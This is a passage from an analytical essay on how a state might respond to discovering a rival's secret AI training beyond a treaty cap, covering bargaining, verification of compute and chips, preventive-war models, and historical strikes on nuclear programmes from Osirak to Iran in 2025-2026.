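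Fearon's argument that AI cannot overcome a nuclear deterrent therefore supports a new bargain as well as acquiescence. A discovering state that accepts his argument needs much weaker guarantees. The guarantees may not have to be permanent, because the discovering state might catch up or find another source of strength.

### Protection, threats and reassurance

The violator can also try to avoid an attack without settling the dispute. Mueller describes three approaches for a state that leads in AI and fears a preventive strike.

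He calls one "protect and preempt". The leader hides, disperses or hardens its facilities so that an attack seems unlikely to succeed. The leader pays most of the cost in advance, and an attacker may need only one weak point. The leader could also destroy a rival's means of attack first, but that risks starting the war it wants to avoid. Even defensive measures could backfire for a state caught cheating. If it moves its models to new sites to protect them from missiles, the state that discovered the cheating will probably conclude that the cheater is hiding more.

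Under "threaten and respond", the leader threatens to retaliate severely enough that an attack would not be worthwhile. An explicit red line makes the threat more credible but also shows a rival how far it can safely go. The threat protects the violator's lead without making that lead any less alarming, so the discovering state would still have a reason to look for a less conspicuous method of attack.

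The "reassure and reward" approach, in which the leader makes peace more attractive to its rival, is the closest to a bargain. Mueller's examples include joint development, exchanges of technology, greater transparency and leaving AI facilities deliberately vulnerable. He thinks rewards work best if they continue over time, depend on good behaviour and leave little to gain from breaking the agreement. By that standard, continuing access to new models is better than a single gift. He also warns that sharing technology makes a rival more able to attack. The ability to trace a cyberattack to its source, by contrast, protects a state without threatening anyone.

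Mueller also advises a leader whose rival is already nervous not to exaggerate the military power that AGI will bring. The violator may be tempted to boast about its hidden models to get better terms, but the boast would also strengthen the case for attacking it.

Mazarr combines restraint, assurance and resilience in a strategy he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He admits that the two states trust each other too little for these promises to be enough, but thinks the promises could be a basis for further measures, such as cooperation against terrorists who want AI-designed pathogens. Each state would also invest in intelligence about the other's progress, keep developing its own AI and make its society more resistant to AI-enabled harm. His model is the Cold War balance, in which both sides had second-strike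 capability.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so that no single advance gives one state control over the rest. If he is right, the violator's lead is probably narrower than it looks, and there is time to negotiate. He accepts that a single, profound threshold could change this. His plan also relies on the discovering state not falling decisively behind, but if it discovers the cheating late, it may already be that far behind. In that case, it would give up some of its remaining leverage by promising not to attack, so it should ask for something in return.

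Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy requires less trust. It aims to avoid disaster whichever way the race goes, rather than to win the race or slow it. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast interview, Frelinger said that governments act unpredictably when everything depends on expectations about the future, and that some of their fears about AGI are self-induced. Resilience could make those fears less urgent. If stronger power grids, networks and armed forces halved what the discovering state would lose to a hostile violator, from 100 units to 50, the chance of betrayal it could tolerate would double from 30% to 60%. The state could make these improvements by itself, before and during any negotiation, but many of them would take years.

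### A settlement for the hypothetical case

A workable settlement would first freeze the violator's growth, because at the current pace two months of talks without a freeze would raise its lead from eight to one to about ten to one. The discovering state can offer to lift the sanctions it has imposed.

| Step | The violator gives | The discovering state gives | How the violator could defect | How the discovering state could defect |
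|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze, in the first week | Stops training above the cap, declares all its sites and lets inspectors cut power to the hidden data centre | Promises not to attack while the freeze holds | Runs a second hidden site | Uses inspections to choose targets |
| Deposit, by the end of month two | Ships the hidden chips to a neutral country, which supervises their use | Deposits a smaller number of its own chips and suspends some sanctions | Ships older chips and keeps the best | Presses the host to disable the violator's chips without cause |
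| Sharing, in months three to twelve | Provides supervised access to the hidden models, then the training methods, then the weights | Lifts the other sanctions in stages and opens its own sites to inspection | Hands over weaker or sabotaged models | Uses the methods to train past the violator |
| New cap, after month twelve | Accepts a common limit at the level both have reached | Accepts the same limit and drops its claims over the first violation | Resumes secret training | Resumes training, or attacks from a stronger position |

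If the freeze is genuine, it prevents any further shift in power, so the discovering state loses its main reason to attack that month. The freeze also lets that state catch up without the violator's help. A discovering state that doubled its capability every six months would close an eight-to-one gap with a frozen rival in eighteen months. But catching up this way would require training far above the old cap, which is why sharing comes next.

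Short steps keep the penalties small enough for governments to accept. If resuming secret work for two months would gain the violator 5% of the stake, and the discovering state has a 90% chance of detecting it, a deposit worth about 5.6% of the stake, lost if the violator is caught, is enough to make cheating unprofitable. If one betrayal could win the violator 60% of the stake, the deposit would have to be worth about 67%, which no government would hand over.

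The penalties should also take effect without a new decision to punish. Patell and Guest point to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which a complaint of serious non-compliance brought back UN sanctions automatically unless the Security Council voted within a set time to keep them suspended. A permanent member could veto the continued suspension but not the return of sanctions. In this settlement, the discovering state's sanctions could return, and the host could disable the violator's chips, unless both governments agreed within thirty days that the complaint was unfounded. The violator would want some protection against false accusations, which a panel of neutral inspectors could provide, though every extra stage of review gives a real cheat more time.

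The deposit covers only the chips the violator has declared. A second hidden site would be more dangerous than the original, because it could begin with the existing models. RAND recommends linking each state's position after AGI to its conduct beforehand, and setting this up early, while detection and punishment can still support it. The two governments could guarantee each other access to any later model above the cap, and withdraw the guarantee from whichever broke the limit. Losing the guarantee would matter much less to a violator that expected to win the race to AGI than to one that thought it might lose.

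The violator also has reasons to distrust the discovering state, which by the end of the year would have the same models, a detailed map of the violator's data centres and perhaps a wish for revenge. The discovering state's chips in the neutral country give it something to lose, and the violator's inspectors could watch for new training runs. The violator may still refuse to hand over the weights, since on the earlier figures it would accept an even split only if it put the chance of an attack at 50% or more. The discovering state might then have to settle for the freeze and the deposit, which would leave it behind but stop it falling further back.

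Even the full settlement would punish the violator lightly, since the violator would keep its models and end the year level with its rival. Iklé thought this outcome too mild to deter a cheat, and other states would notice the leniency. The discovering state could insist that the violator's deposit remain much larger than its own for ten years, or demand a share of the profits already made from the hidden models. Such demands would make cheating less attractive to the next government considering it, but would also make this violator more likely to walk away and keep training.

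## How much the discovering state can know

The hidden data centre proves that the violator cheated, but it doesn't show how capable the violator's models are, whether a second site exists, or how much further the lead will grow. From the same satellite photographs, one government could estimate the lead at two to one and another at thirty to one. The first might accept the new balance or bargain over it, while the second might consider war.

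### Why hidden arming can lead to an attack without proof

The models of preventive war described so far assume that both sides know power is shifting. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts result from military investment. Because this investment is a government's choice, a rival may be able to deter it, but the government may also be able to hide it.

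The simplest version of the model has two states and two periods. In the first period, one state (the target) decides whether to pay for a weapons programme that would deliver weapons in the second. Meanwhile, its rival looks for evidence of arming, which it finds with some fixed probability if the target is arming and never finds otherwise. The rival then either attacks, which stops the programme, or offers a peaceful division of whatever the two states dispute.

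Suppose the weapons would shift 40 units of value from the rival to the target. The target would spend 5 units on the programme, and the rival would lose 10 by attacking. A rival that is certain to see any programme will attack if the target starts one, because losing 10 units is better than losing 40. The target knows it would waste its 5 units, so it doesn't arm, and there is no war.

If an attack would cost the rival more than 40, it never attacks, and the target can arm openly. Two nuclear powers may well be in this position. With better intelligence, the discovering state would then know more about its loss but would still not attack.

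War becomes possible when the rival could bear the losses from an attack and the programme is easy to hide. Suppose the rival would find evidence of a programme only half the time. If it attacked only when it had evidence, the target could give up 5 units for an even chance of gaining 40. The target would be tempted to arm in secret and finish before the rival could react (a fait accompli). The rival can foresee this, so finding nothing doesn't fully reassure it, and it may attack a target that isn't arming.

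### How sure a government has to be

A state may need little certainty to justify an attack. In a simplified calculation, the probability above which attacking is worthwhile equals the state's losses from the attack divided by the losses it would prevent, as in Patell and Guest's condition for tolerating a possible betrayal. If an unchecked programme would cause the discovering state 40 units of loss and an attack certain to stop it would cause 10, attacking is worthwhile once the state thinks the programme is more than 25% likely to exist. If the attack would cause only 4 units of loss, the threshold falls to 10%. A more reliable attack also lowers the threshold. Both changes make war attractive on weaker evidence, and a government that acts on weaker evidence will be wrong more often.

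Debs and Monteiro's full result also accounts for how the target responds. If the target always armed, its rival would always attack and the target would waste its money. If it never armed, its rival would have no reason to attack without evidence, so the target would gain by arming secretly. Each state therefore has to be somewhat unpredictable. The table shows results for the example above, calculated with the formulas in the proofs that Debs and Monteiro corrected in 2016.

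| Chance of finding evidence if the target arms | Cost of an attack | Belief above which an attack pays | How often the target arms | How often the rival attacks after finding nothing | Share of attacks that hit a target that wasn't arming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 25% | 40% | 75% | 56% |
| 50% | 4 | 10% | 18% | 75% | 79% |
| 80% | 10 | 25% | 63% | 38% | 20% |
| 90% | 10 | 25% | never | never | no attacks |

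When the attacker loses less by attacking, the target arms less than half as often, but nearly four in five attacks are mistakes. Better detection reduces both the number of attacks and the share that are mistaken. Once the chance of finding evidence reaches 87.5%, the target stops arming, because the average gain from getting away with it no longer exceeds the 5 units it would spend. At 80% the target arms more often than at 50%, because a search that finds nothing is more reassuring. The target can therefore arm more often before its rival prefers to attack on suspicion.

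The required detection rate is so high partly because an attack does the target little harm in this model. The rival never offers the target more than the target could get by fighting, so a target that is attacked loses only the money it spent. A lower rate would be enough if the target's government expected an attack to remove it from office or kill its leaders.

Debs and Monteiro also extend the model over many periods and measure an attack's effectiveness by how long it keeps the target from arming. Suppose the states divide a stake of 100 each period, permanent arming would shift 40 of it every period, an attack has a one-time cost of 40, and the discount factor is again 0.9. Their formulas imply that an attack that prevents arming for one period is worthwhile if the rival thinks the chance that the target is arming is above about 12%. If the attack prevents arming for nine periods, the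 threshold falls to about 2%. Effective attacks also make it harder to buy the target off, because the rival would have to keep paying it not to arm and may prefer an attack that ends both the danger and the payments.

After discovery, the discovering state knows that its rival cheated but not how much further power will shift. Suppose inspectors have shut down the known data centre, a second one would mean a loss of 40 for the discovering state, and an attack would mean a loss of 10. On a simple calculation, attacking is worthwhile if the chance of a second site is above 25%, and a government that has just missed eighteen months of cheating could easily put the chance higher than that. But this calculation assumes that the state can attack a site it hasn't found. Without a location, it would have to attack the violator's power grid or chip factories, or occupy the country, and the loss from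 attacking would no longer be 10.

### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq had come very close to building nuclear weapons before the Gulf War of 1991, and American intelligence had not realised how close. Iraq then concealed parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological weapons programme for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected and revealed them. By 1996, however, Iraq had suspended its programmes and planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

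In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing forbidden weapons. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), they based this conclusion almost entirely on presumption. Analysts were not surprised by the lack of direct evidence, because Iraq was good at hiding things. The case fits the model well, because the United States attacked a much weaker state without proof and found no active programme.

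Debs and Monteiro argue that inspections could not have helped much, because inspectors couldn't prove that Iraq had no programme. Coe and Vaynman disagree, because they think inspectors could have watched every possible facility continuously for a small fraction of the cost of the war. As evidence, they cite the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion and settled the question at modest cost in the middle of an insurgency. But that search took place under military occupation, and Saddam would never have offered such access.

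Saddam Hussein had a reason to resist inspections that had nothing to do with weapons. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The inspectors wanted to enter his palaces, which were large enough to hide serious weapons work but were also where he lived. They wanted to question the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected him. Iraq obstructed inspections mostly at sites like these. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, though some of their analysts suggested he might be worried about his security.

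In *When Deterrence Fails*, Schram (2020) asks why Saddam accepted the risk of invasion. In 1998, after Iraq turned inspectors away, the United States bombed Iraqi weapons facilities for four days. Schram argues that Saddam expected another short bombing campaign, so America's skill at limited strikes may have made its threat of war less effective. A violator that expects sabotage rather than war might likewise stall inspectors for too long.

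Iraq is weak evidence for what would happen between two AI powers. Debs and Monteiro chose the case to illustrate their theory, and historians still argue about how much the fear of weapons contributed to the decision to invade. In their model, a rival may miss real evidence but never finds false evidence, but an Iraqi informant made up a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories, which American officials repeated in public. Above all, Iraq had no nuclear weapons and its army had already lost one war to the United States, so Washington could expect a fairly easy victory. A government considering an attack on a nuclear power would probably want much better evidence.

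### Estimating a rival's progress

A state that suspects a programme can delay an attack. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models one state that may pursue nuclear weapons over many periods and another that gets imperfect information about its efforts and progress. Unless they reach a deal, the observing state waits to attack until the weapon seems imminent, because waiting postpones the losses from war and the programme might stall.

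Whether this works depends partly on luck. The programme may advance suddenly, and the observer may learn of an advance late or never. The result can be a surprise weapon, a crisis over suspected progress, or possibly a war over progress that never happened. In Bas and Coe's model, no war occurs once the rival has the weapon, because the observer prefers to offer better terms. An attack makes sense only while the programme is close to success.

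Suppose the violator has a 10% chance each month of reaching a level at which an attack would no longer help, and the discovering state would learn of this only half the time. After six months without news, the chance that the violator has already reached that level is about 31%. The discovering state can't tell whether it still has time to wait or has already waited too long, so it might fight a war it didn't need or one that can no longer achieve anything.

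A state needs a certain amount of enriched uranium or plutonium to build a nuclear bomb, and experts can estimate how long it would take to produce. But nobody knows which AI model would be powerful enough to make an attack futile, or whether any would. Analysts in the discovering state could know exactly how many chips the violator has and still disagree about how close it is to having such a model.

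Another paper by Bas and Coe finds that agreements to stop a nuclear programme are most likely when the programme is rudimentary or when others believe that it is close to success. A late deal has to be more generous and backed by the threat of immediate conflict if it is broken, whereas sanctions might have been enough earlier. A state that expects to be offered a generous late deal will refuse an early one and continue its programme. If the same is true of AI, the violator has a reason to make its programme look nearly complete during negotiations, even though that also risks provoking an attack.

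More intelligence may not solve these problems. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Bas and Coe conclude that better intelligence, sabotage and the ability to attack can discourage some states from seeking nuclear weapons but encourage others. They recommend judging each policy by its likely effect on each potential proliferator.

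### Inspections that reveal too much

The discovering state can try to reduce its uncertainty by asking the violator to open its sites, but Coe and Vaynman explain why an honest government might refuse. Inspections must reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the inspecting state could use what it learns to attack or to win an arms race. If no level of access meets both requirements, the two sides can't make a deal even though both would be better off with one.

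How closely a state needs watching depends on how quickly it could succeed by cheating. Suppose complying brings it benefits worth 20, which it loses if it is caught or if its programme succeeds and becomes known. Success would be worth 60, and each month of cheating costs 1. If a month's work has a 10% chance of success, cheating gains the state 5 on average, before counting the lost benefits, and a 17% monthly chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the chance of success is 30%, the average gain is 17, and the chance of detection must be about 79%. AI that speeds up its own development would therefore need much closer monitoring. This calculation follows Coe and Vaynman in assuming that everyone learns immediately when a programme succeeds. A state could keep a successful AI model secret, so the real requirement would be higher still.

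They find this conflict between transparency and security in very different periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily watch being built, but never agreed limits on air or land forces. France wanted inspections, but Britain resisted because inspections would have revealed what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had so few military supplies that France, on learning this, might have stopped relying on its promise of protection.

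The negotiations over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty are more encouraging. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they couldn't accept the same inspections at their own most secret factories. In the second round of talks, the negotiators settled on regular access to a single production facility, with a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments thought the inspections were good enough and signed the treaty in 1987.

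Late discovery makes such a compromise harder. The discovering state will want much more access than the old treaty gave it, because the old inspections missed the programme. The violator will want to give less, because the inspectors come from a government that may be considering an attack and could use their reports to choose targets. A neutral inspectorate could help if, as Coe and Vaynman suggest, it reported only whether a state is complying, but both governments would have to trust it not to leak.

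The discovering state therefore shouldn't treat a refusal of full access as strong evidence of a second site. Suppose it thinks there is a 40% chance that the violator has a second site, and expects a violator with one to refuse 90% of the time. If a violator without one would refuse only 10% of the time, a refusal raises the estimate to 86%. But if it would refuse 60% of the time because it feared an attack, the estimate rises only to 50%. Senior American officials seem to have reasoned about Iraq as in the first case, when the second was closer to the truth.

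### Why AI is hard to monitor

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe compare 24 military technologies to see why states have managed to limit some and not others. One factor is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. The other is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it, because inspecting a widely used technology may reveal secrets unrelated to the treaty.

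Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses, and its sites are fairly isolated, so inspectors who visit a reactor learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces. In the 1960s, West German officials worried that inspectors might steal nuclear industrial secrets but raised no wider security concern. Many states have accepted intrusive nuclear inspections.

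Anti-satellite weapons were much harder to limit. By the 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both superpowers used satellites for many military and civilian purposes. When President Carter sought a ban, the Soviet Union wanted to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans couldn't find a way to prove it wasn't a weapon. The Reagan administration later told Congress that inspections might reveal too much about American forces and industry, and the two governments never agreed on a ban.

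AI has both problems, which is why Vaynman and Volpe place it in their "dead zone" for arms control. Any signs of military use would probably be hidden in a system's code. Hickey (2024) adds in *The GPT Dilemma* that foundation models, large models that people can adapt to many tasks, have broad abilities that make it easier to convert a civilian model to military use.

The hypothetical treaty avoids part of this problem. It caps all training above a certain amount of computing power, whatever the purpose, so inspectors don't have to decide whether a model is a weapon. They still have to tell a forbidden training run from permitted work on the same chips, such as answering customers' questions. The data centres they visit may also serve banks, hospitals and intelligence agencies, so inspections could still reveal other secrets.

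Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states try to restrict behaviour when limits on a technology are too hard to verify. With AI, that would mean watching for attacks rather than for training runs. They acknowledge that a state could then respond only after the damage was done, which is a serious drawback for a state whose problem is late discovery. MAIM has the same difficulty, because a state can't threaten a project it hasn't detected.

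### What verification could show about a hidden programme

The discovering state could learn more about the violator's hardware than about other parts of its programme. Suppose satellite images and electricity records suggest that the hidden site held about 100,000 chips like Nvidia's H100. Each can do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and developers might achieve 40% of that in practice. In eighteen months the site could have done about 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, nearly 2,000 times the limit for a single training run in MIRI's draft treaty. The chips' maximum speed doesn't depend on the violator's algorithms or staff, so counting the chips sets an upper limit on the programme's size.

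Converting that ceiling into an estimate of what the models can do is much harder. Estimates of the chip count might differ by a factor of two, and estimates of how intensively the violator used the chips by a factor of 1.5. If better algorithms might also have made each operation one to five times as productive, the highest overall estimate is fifteen times the lowest. If capability rose in proportion, a central estimate of eight to one would have a range from about two to one to about thirty to one.

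The violator's own records could narrow the range. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights they hold in memory. Inspectors could compare the snapshots with a developer's account of its training and rerun short parts of the training to check that they produce the recorded weights. A violator is unlikely to have fitted a secret site with such a system, but it might have kept ordinary records that inspectors could check in a similar way. The main problem would be omissions. If the records accounted for 90% of the computing that the hidden site could have done, the remaining 10% would still be nearly 200 times the limit in MIRI's draft.

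Inspectors could look for a second site by comparing the number of chips the violator has made or bought with the number they can find. Suppose it acquired five million advanced chips and inspectors count 4.8 million, leaving 200,000 missing. If breakage and scrapping account for between 100,000 and 200,000 of those, up to 100,000 may be hidden. That would rule out a secret site with a million chips, but not a second site as large as the first. A violator with its own chip factories could falsify its production figures, so inspectors would need access to the factories.

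None of these methods can show that the violator has deleted its models. But the violator needs many chips to run those models as researchers on a large scale, so inspectors who have found most of its chips can put some limit on the remaining shift, even if they never learn how large the completed shift is. That limit would loosen over time. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the rate cited in MIRI's draft, then after two years the same chips could do work that would previously have taken nine times as many. The discovering state would need access to the violator's researchers to learn whether its algorithms were improving that fast.

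## Whether an attack could take back the gain

Even if the discovering state knew exactly what the violator had gained, it might be unable to remove the gain by force. An attack could destroy the gain, leave it intact but delay further growth, or start a war that the discovering state wins, allowing it to dictate new terms such as permanent inspections. Dictating terms to a nuclear power means defeating it first, so anyone who proposes a limited attack has to show that the attack would destroy or delay enough to be worth the risk.

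### What force can reach

Data centres and chips are the easiest part to attack, because they are large, fixed and slow to replace. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips with uranium, which gave the states that controlled it power over who could build a bomb. But the hidden data centre may hold only a small fraction of the violator's chips. If it holds 100,000 and the violator owns five million, destroying the site removes 2% of them, and the violator can move the work to commercial data centres. To cause a year's delay, the attacker would probably have to go beyond a limited attack and hit many sites that serve ordinary customers, or the factories that make replacement chips.

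Model weights are much harder to destroy. A model with two trillion parameters takes up about four terabytes, which fits on one hard disk. If the violator keeps ten copies in different places and the attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all ten is only about 35%, and the attacker would never know whether it had succeeded.

Weights are useless without chips to run them on, though. Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might keep it uncompetitive even if it had the same models as the United States. Destroying chips would likewise limit how much research the violator's models could do. Delaney also suggests that a saboteur could corrupt a rival's models, or just claim to have done so, and leave the rival unable to trust them for sensitive work. That would reduce the gain without deleting any copies, at least until the violator had checked its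 models or trained new ones.

The violator's researchers have also learned which methods work, and they have presumably written most of it down. David Albright, a former UN nuclear inspector, said of Israel's killing of Iranian nuclear scientists that "everyone agrees knowledge can’t be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed" (The Straits Times, *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*). By know-how he seems to mean the practical skill of making a design work, which is hard to pass on in a document. An attacker that killed AI researchers would be killing civilians, and would probably destroy less know-how than Israel did, because the violator's models already do much of the research for their successors and part of the skill is in their weights.

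Destroying the data centre would leave intact the weapons and defences that the violator had already built with its models' help, such as better drones and repaired computer networks, and the violator could use some of them to retaliate. Weapons already in the field are hard to remove. After months of American and Israeli strikes, US intelligence agencies estimated with low confidence that Iran still had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, according to Yeni Şafak's *Iran retains an estimated 1,500-2,500 missiles, WSJ reports*.

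An attack on chips would therefore slow or stop the remaining shift but leave most of the completed shift in place. In the example with compounding growth, the violator has a capability of 800 at discovery and the discovering state has 100. An attack that halts the violator's progress for a year keeps it at 800 instead of letting it reach 3,200, but the violator keeps its models, so the attack alone leaves the ratio at eight to one. To lower the ratio, the discovering state has to grow during the delay. If it doubles its capability every six months, it reaches 400 by the end of the year and the ratio falls to two to one. If the violator instead keeps enough chips to double its own capability every eighteen months, the ratio falls only to about 3.2 to one.

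### What a delay is worth

To judge a limited attack, the discovering state can multiply the chance that it works (*s*) by the months of delay if it does (*D*). It should then subtract the months that the violator would win back by restarting faster and hiding better (*h*). The result, multiplied by the value of one month's delay (*v*), has to exceed the chance of retaliation (*r*) times the loss from it (*L*):

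(*sD* − *h*)*v* > *rL*.

Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of delaying the violator by twelve months, so the expected delay is six months. Whether or not the attack works, the violator then puts more money into a better-hidden programme and recovers two months, which leaves an expected net delay of four months. If there is a 10% chance that the discovering state would lose 40% of the stake to retaliation, its expected loss is 4% of the stake. The attack is worthwhile only if each month of delay is worth more than 1% of the stake.

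The value of each month of delay depends on how the discovering state uses it. In the earlier example, the violator's chance of winning a war was 50% before it cheated and 60% at discovery, and was on course for 80%. If the discovering state stays under the cap, an attack only postpones the remaining 20-point gain. If that state values a gain next month at 99% of the same gain today, each month of delay is worth 1% of those 20 points, or 0.2% of the stake. If it instead drops the cap and doubles its capability every six months, eighteen months of delay would let it close the eight-to-one gap, preventing the 20-point gain and reversing the 10 points the violator had already gained. That 30-point benefit averages about 1.7% of the stake per month.

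| Attack | Average delay before the restart | Months won back by the restart | Net delay | Expected loss from retaliation | Benefit if the discovering state stays under the cap | Benefit if it catches up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of a 12-month delay | 6 months | 2 | 4 months | 4% of the stake | 0.8% | 6.7% |
| The same, with an 18-month delay | 9 months | 2 | 7 months | 4% | 1.4% | 11.7% |
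| 25% chance of a 12-month delay | 3 months | 2 | 1 month | 4% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| 50% chance of a 12-month delay, very fast restart | 6 months | 7 | −1 month | 4% | −0.2% | −1.7% |
| 50% chance of a 12-month delay, 10% risk of a nuclear reply that costs the whole stake | 6 months | 2 | 4 months | 10% | 0.8% | 6.7% |

If the state that discovers the cheating stays under the cap, attacking leaves it worse off in every row. If it catches up, attacking leaves it better off only in the first two rows. An attack no longer benefits it if the violator hides its sites well enough to halve the chance of success, or if there is a modest risk of nuclear retaliation.

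These figures assume that the discovering state can work undisturbed. If the violator retaliates against its rival's data centres and each side delays the other by a year, the ratio is still eight to one at the end. To catch up, the discovering state would have to protect its own chips before it attacked, and the violator might notice the preparations.

The delay could have other uses. Twelve months would be enough to disperse the nuclear launchers that late discovery left exposed in the earlier example, even if the AI gap stayed the same. It would also leave more time to negotiate a rollback, although the attack itself might end the negotiations. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of an AI race and stress that such risks can arise at several stages of development. A state that wastes the year has to decide again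 whether to attack, this time against a violator that expects it.

### Osirak, Syria and Stuxnet

According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, states have targeted nuclear facilities more than a dozen times since 1941. The best-known case is Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor near Baghdad in June 1981, and people still disagree about whether it worked.

Amos Yadlin, who flew in the raid and later headed Israeli military intelligence, has claimed that Iraq's programme never fully resumed. *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, points instead to how close Iraq had come to a bomb by 1991. In a 2004 policy brief quoted on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Dan Reiter argued that the raid did not substantially delay Iraq's effort and may have hastened it. The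 reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and Iraq would probably have lost its fuel supply if it had tried.

Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, found that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Although the new programme was grossly inefficient, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later. In the formula's terms, the raid caused some delay, but the restart may have more than offset it. This is uncertain because Saddam Hussein might have started a weapons programme anyway. Iraq's effort ended only after the country lost a war in 1991 and had to admit inspectors. The discovering state could hardly expect to impose such terms on a nuclear power.

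Israel's destruction of a building in eastern Syria in September 2007 looks more successful. American officials said it was a nearly complete reactor built with North Korean help. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, concluded in 2011 that it was very likely a reactor. Syria did not retaliate and is not known to have built another. Israel did not officially acknowledge the attack until 2018, which may have made it easier for Syria not to respond. But Syria had depended on foreign help and was in a civil war within four years, so the bombing may not be the main reason it apparently did not rebuild. A violator that had trained its own AI models would still have its experts after losing a data centre.

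Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant in about 2009 and 2010. The United States and Israel reportedly created it together, though neither has officially admitted this. Albright's research institute estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed. Officials in the Obama administration put the delay to Iran's programme at eighteen months to two years, according to the journalist David Sanger. More sceptical experts pointed out that Iran's stock of enriched uranium had kept growing. The operation did not lead to war, which is a much greater risk with an air raid, but it worked best while Iran's engineers did not know why their machines were failing. Security researchers identified the software in 2010.

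### The attacks on Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025 and killed more than a dozen leading nuclear scientists. About a week later the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the programme, but *Defense Department intelligence report suggests U.S. strikes only set back Iran’s nuclear* (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, 2025) reported that analysts at the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) disagreed. The White House called the analysts' assessment "flat-out wrong". *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) collected the other early estimates, and Reuters later reported what US intelligence agencies broadly believed.

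| Who made the estimate | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| DIA, June 2025 | Setback to the programme | A few months |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, June 2025 | Time until Iran could enrich uranium again | Months |
| Tulsi Gabbard, US director of national intelligence, June 2025 | Time to rebuild the three bombed sites | Years |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission, June 2025 | Setback to Iran's ability to build nuclear weapons | Many years |
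| Pentagon, July 2025 | Setback to the programme | One to two years |
| US intelligence agencies, as reported in 2026 | Time Iran would need to build a bomb | Three to six months before the strikes, nine to twelve months after them |

Some of these estimates conflict because they measure different things. Rebuilding three bombed sites could take years, but a state that already has highly enriched uranium might make a bomb without rebuilding them all. Sources also disagreed about the damage itself. The DIA's analysts thought that Iran's centrifuges were largely intact, while The Straits Times reported that the attacks had destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating.

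The uranium seems to have survived. Iran had about 440 kg enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Grossi said in October 2025 that the sites were "massively damaged" but the uranium was largely unaffected, according to Israel National News. The bombing therefore interrupted production but left the existing stock, and an attack on data centres would have roughly the same effect on an AI violator. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, argued that the stock no longer mattered because Iran could not make a weapon without the plant that turned uranium into metal. A similar argument would apply to model weights if the violator had no chips left to run them on.

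A second American and Israeli campaign began on 28 February 2026. Two months later, US intelligence agencies had not changed their estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb. American forces had concentrated on conventional targets, and there were few nuclear targets left that they could easily destroy. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst, thought Iran's uranium was probably too deep underground for American weapons to reach.

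Iran has so far done less than many of these estimates suggest it could. The Straits Times' *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026) reports that Grossi told the UN Security Council on 27 October 2026 that the IAEA had seen no repairs at any of the damaged facilities in the sixteen months since June 2025. Iran may fear another attack, lack some essential equipment, or be working elsewhere. Ephraim Asculai, who spent four decades at Israel's atomic energy commission, said in Israel National News' *The threat from Isfahan* that Iran still has the staff, the knowledge and at least most of the equipment. He was not certain that the damage would delay Iran by more than another two or three years.

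Inspectors can't say which explanation is right, because Iran has shut them out of nearly all its nuclear sites. Before June 2025 they inspected Iranian facilities almost daily. By November 2026 they could no longer verify the location of the highly enriched uranium or of another 8,600 kg enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the bombing began. Inspectors have never seen the plant and don't know exactly where it is, according to Weiss (2026), *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access to nuclear*.

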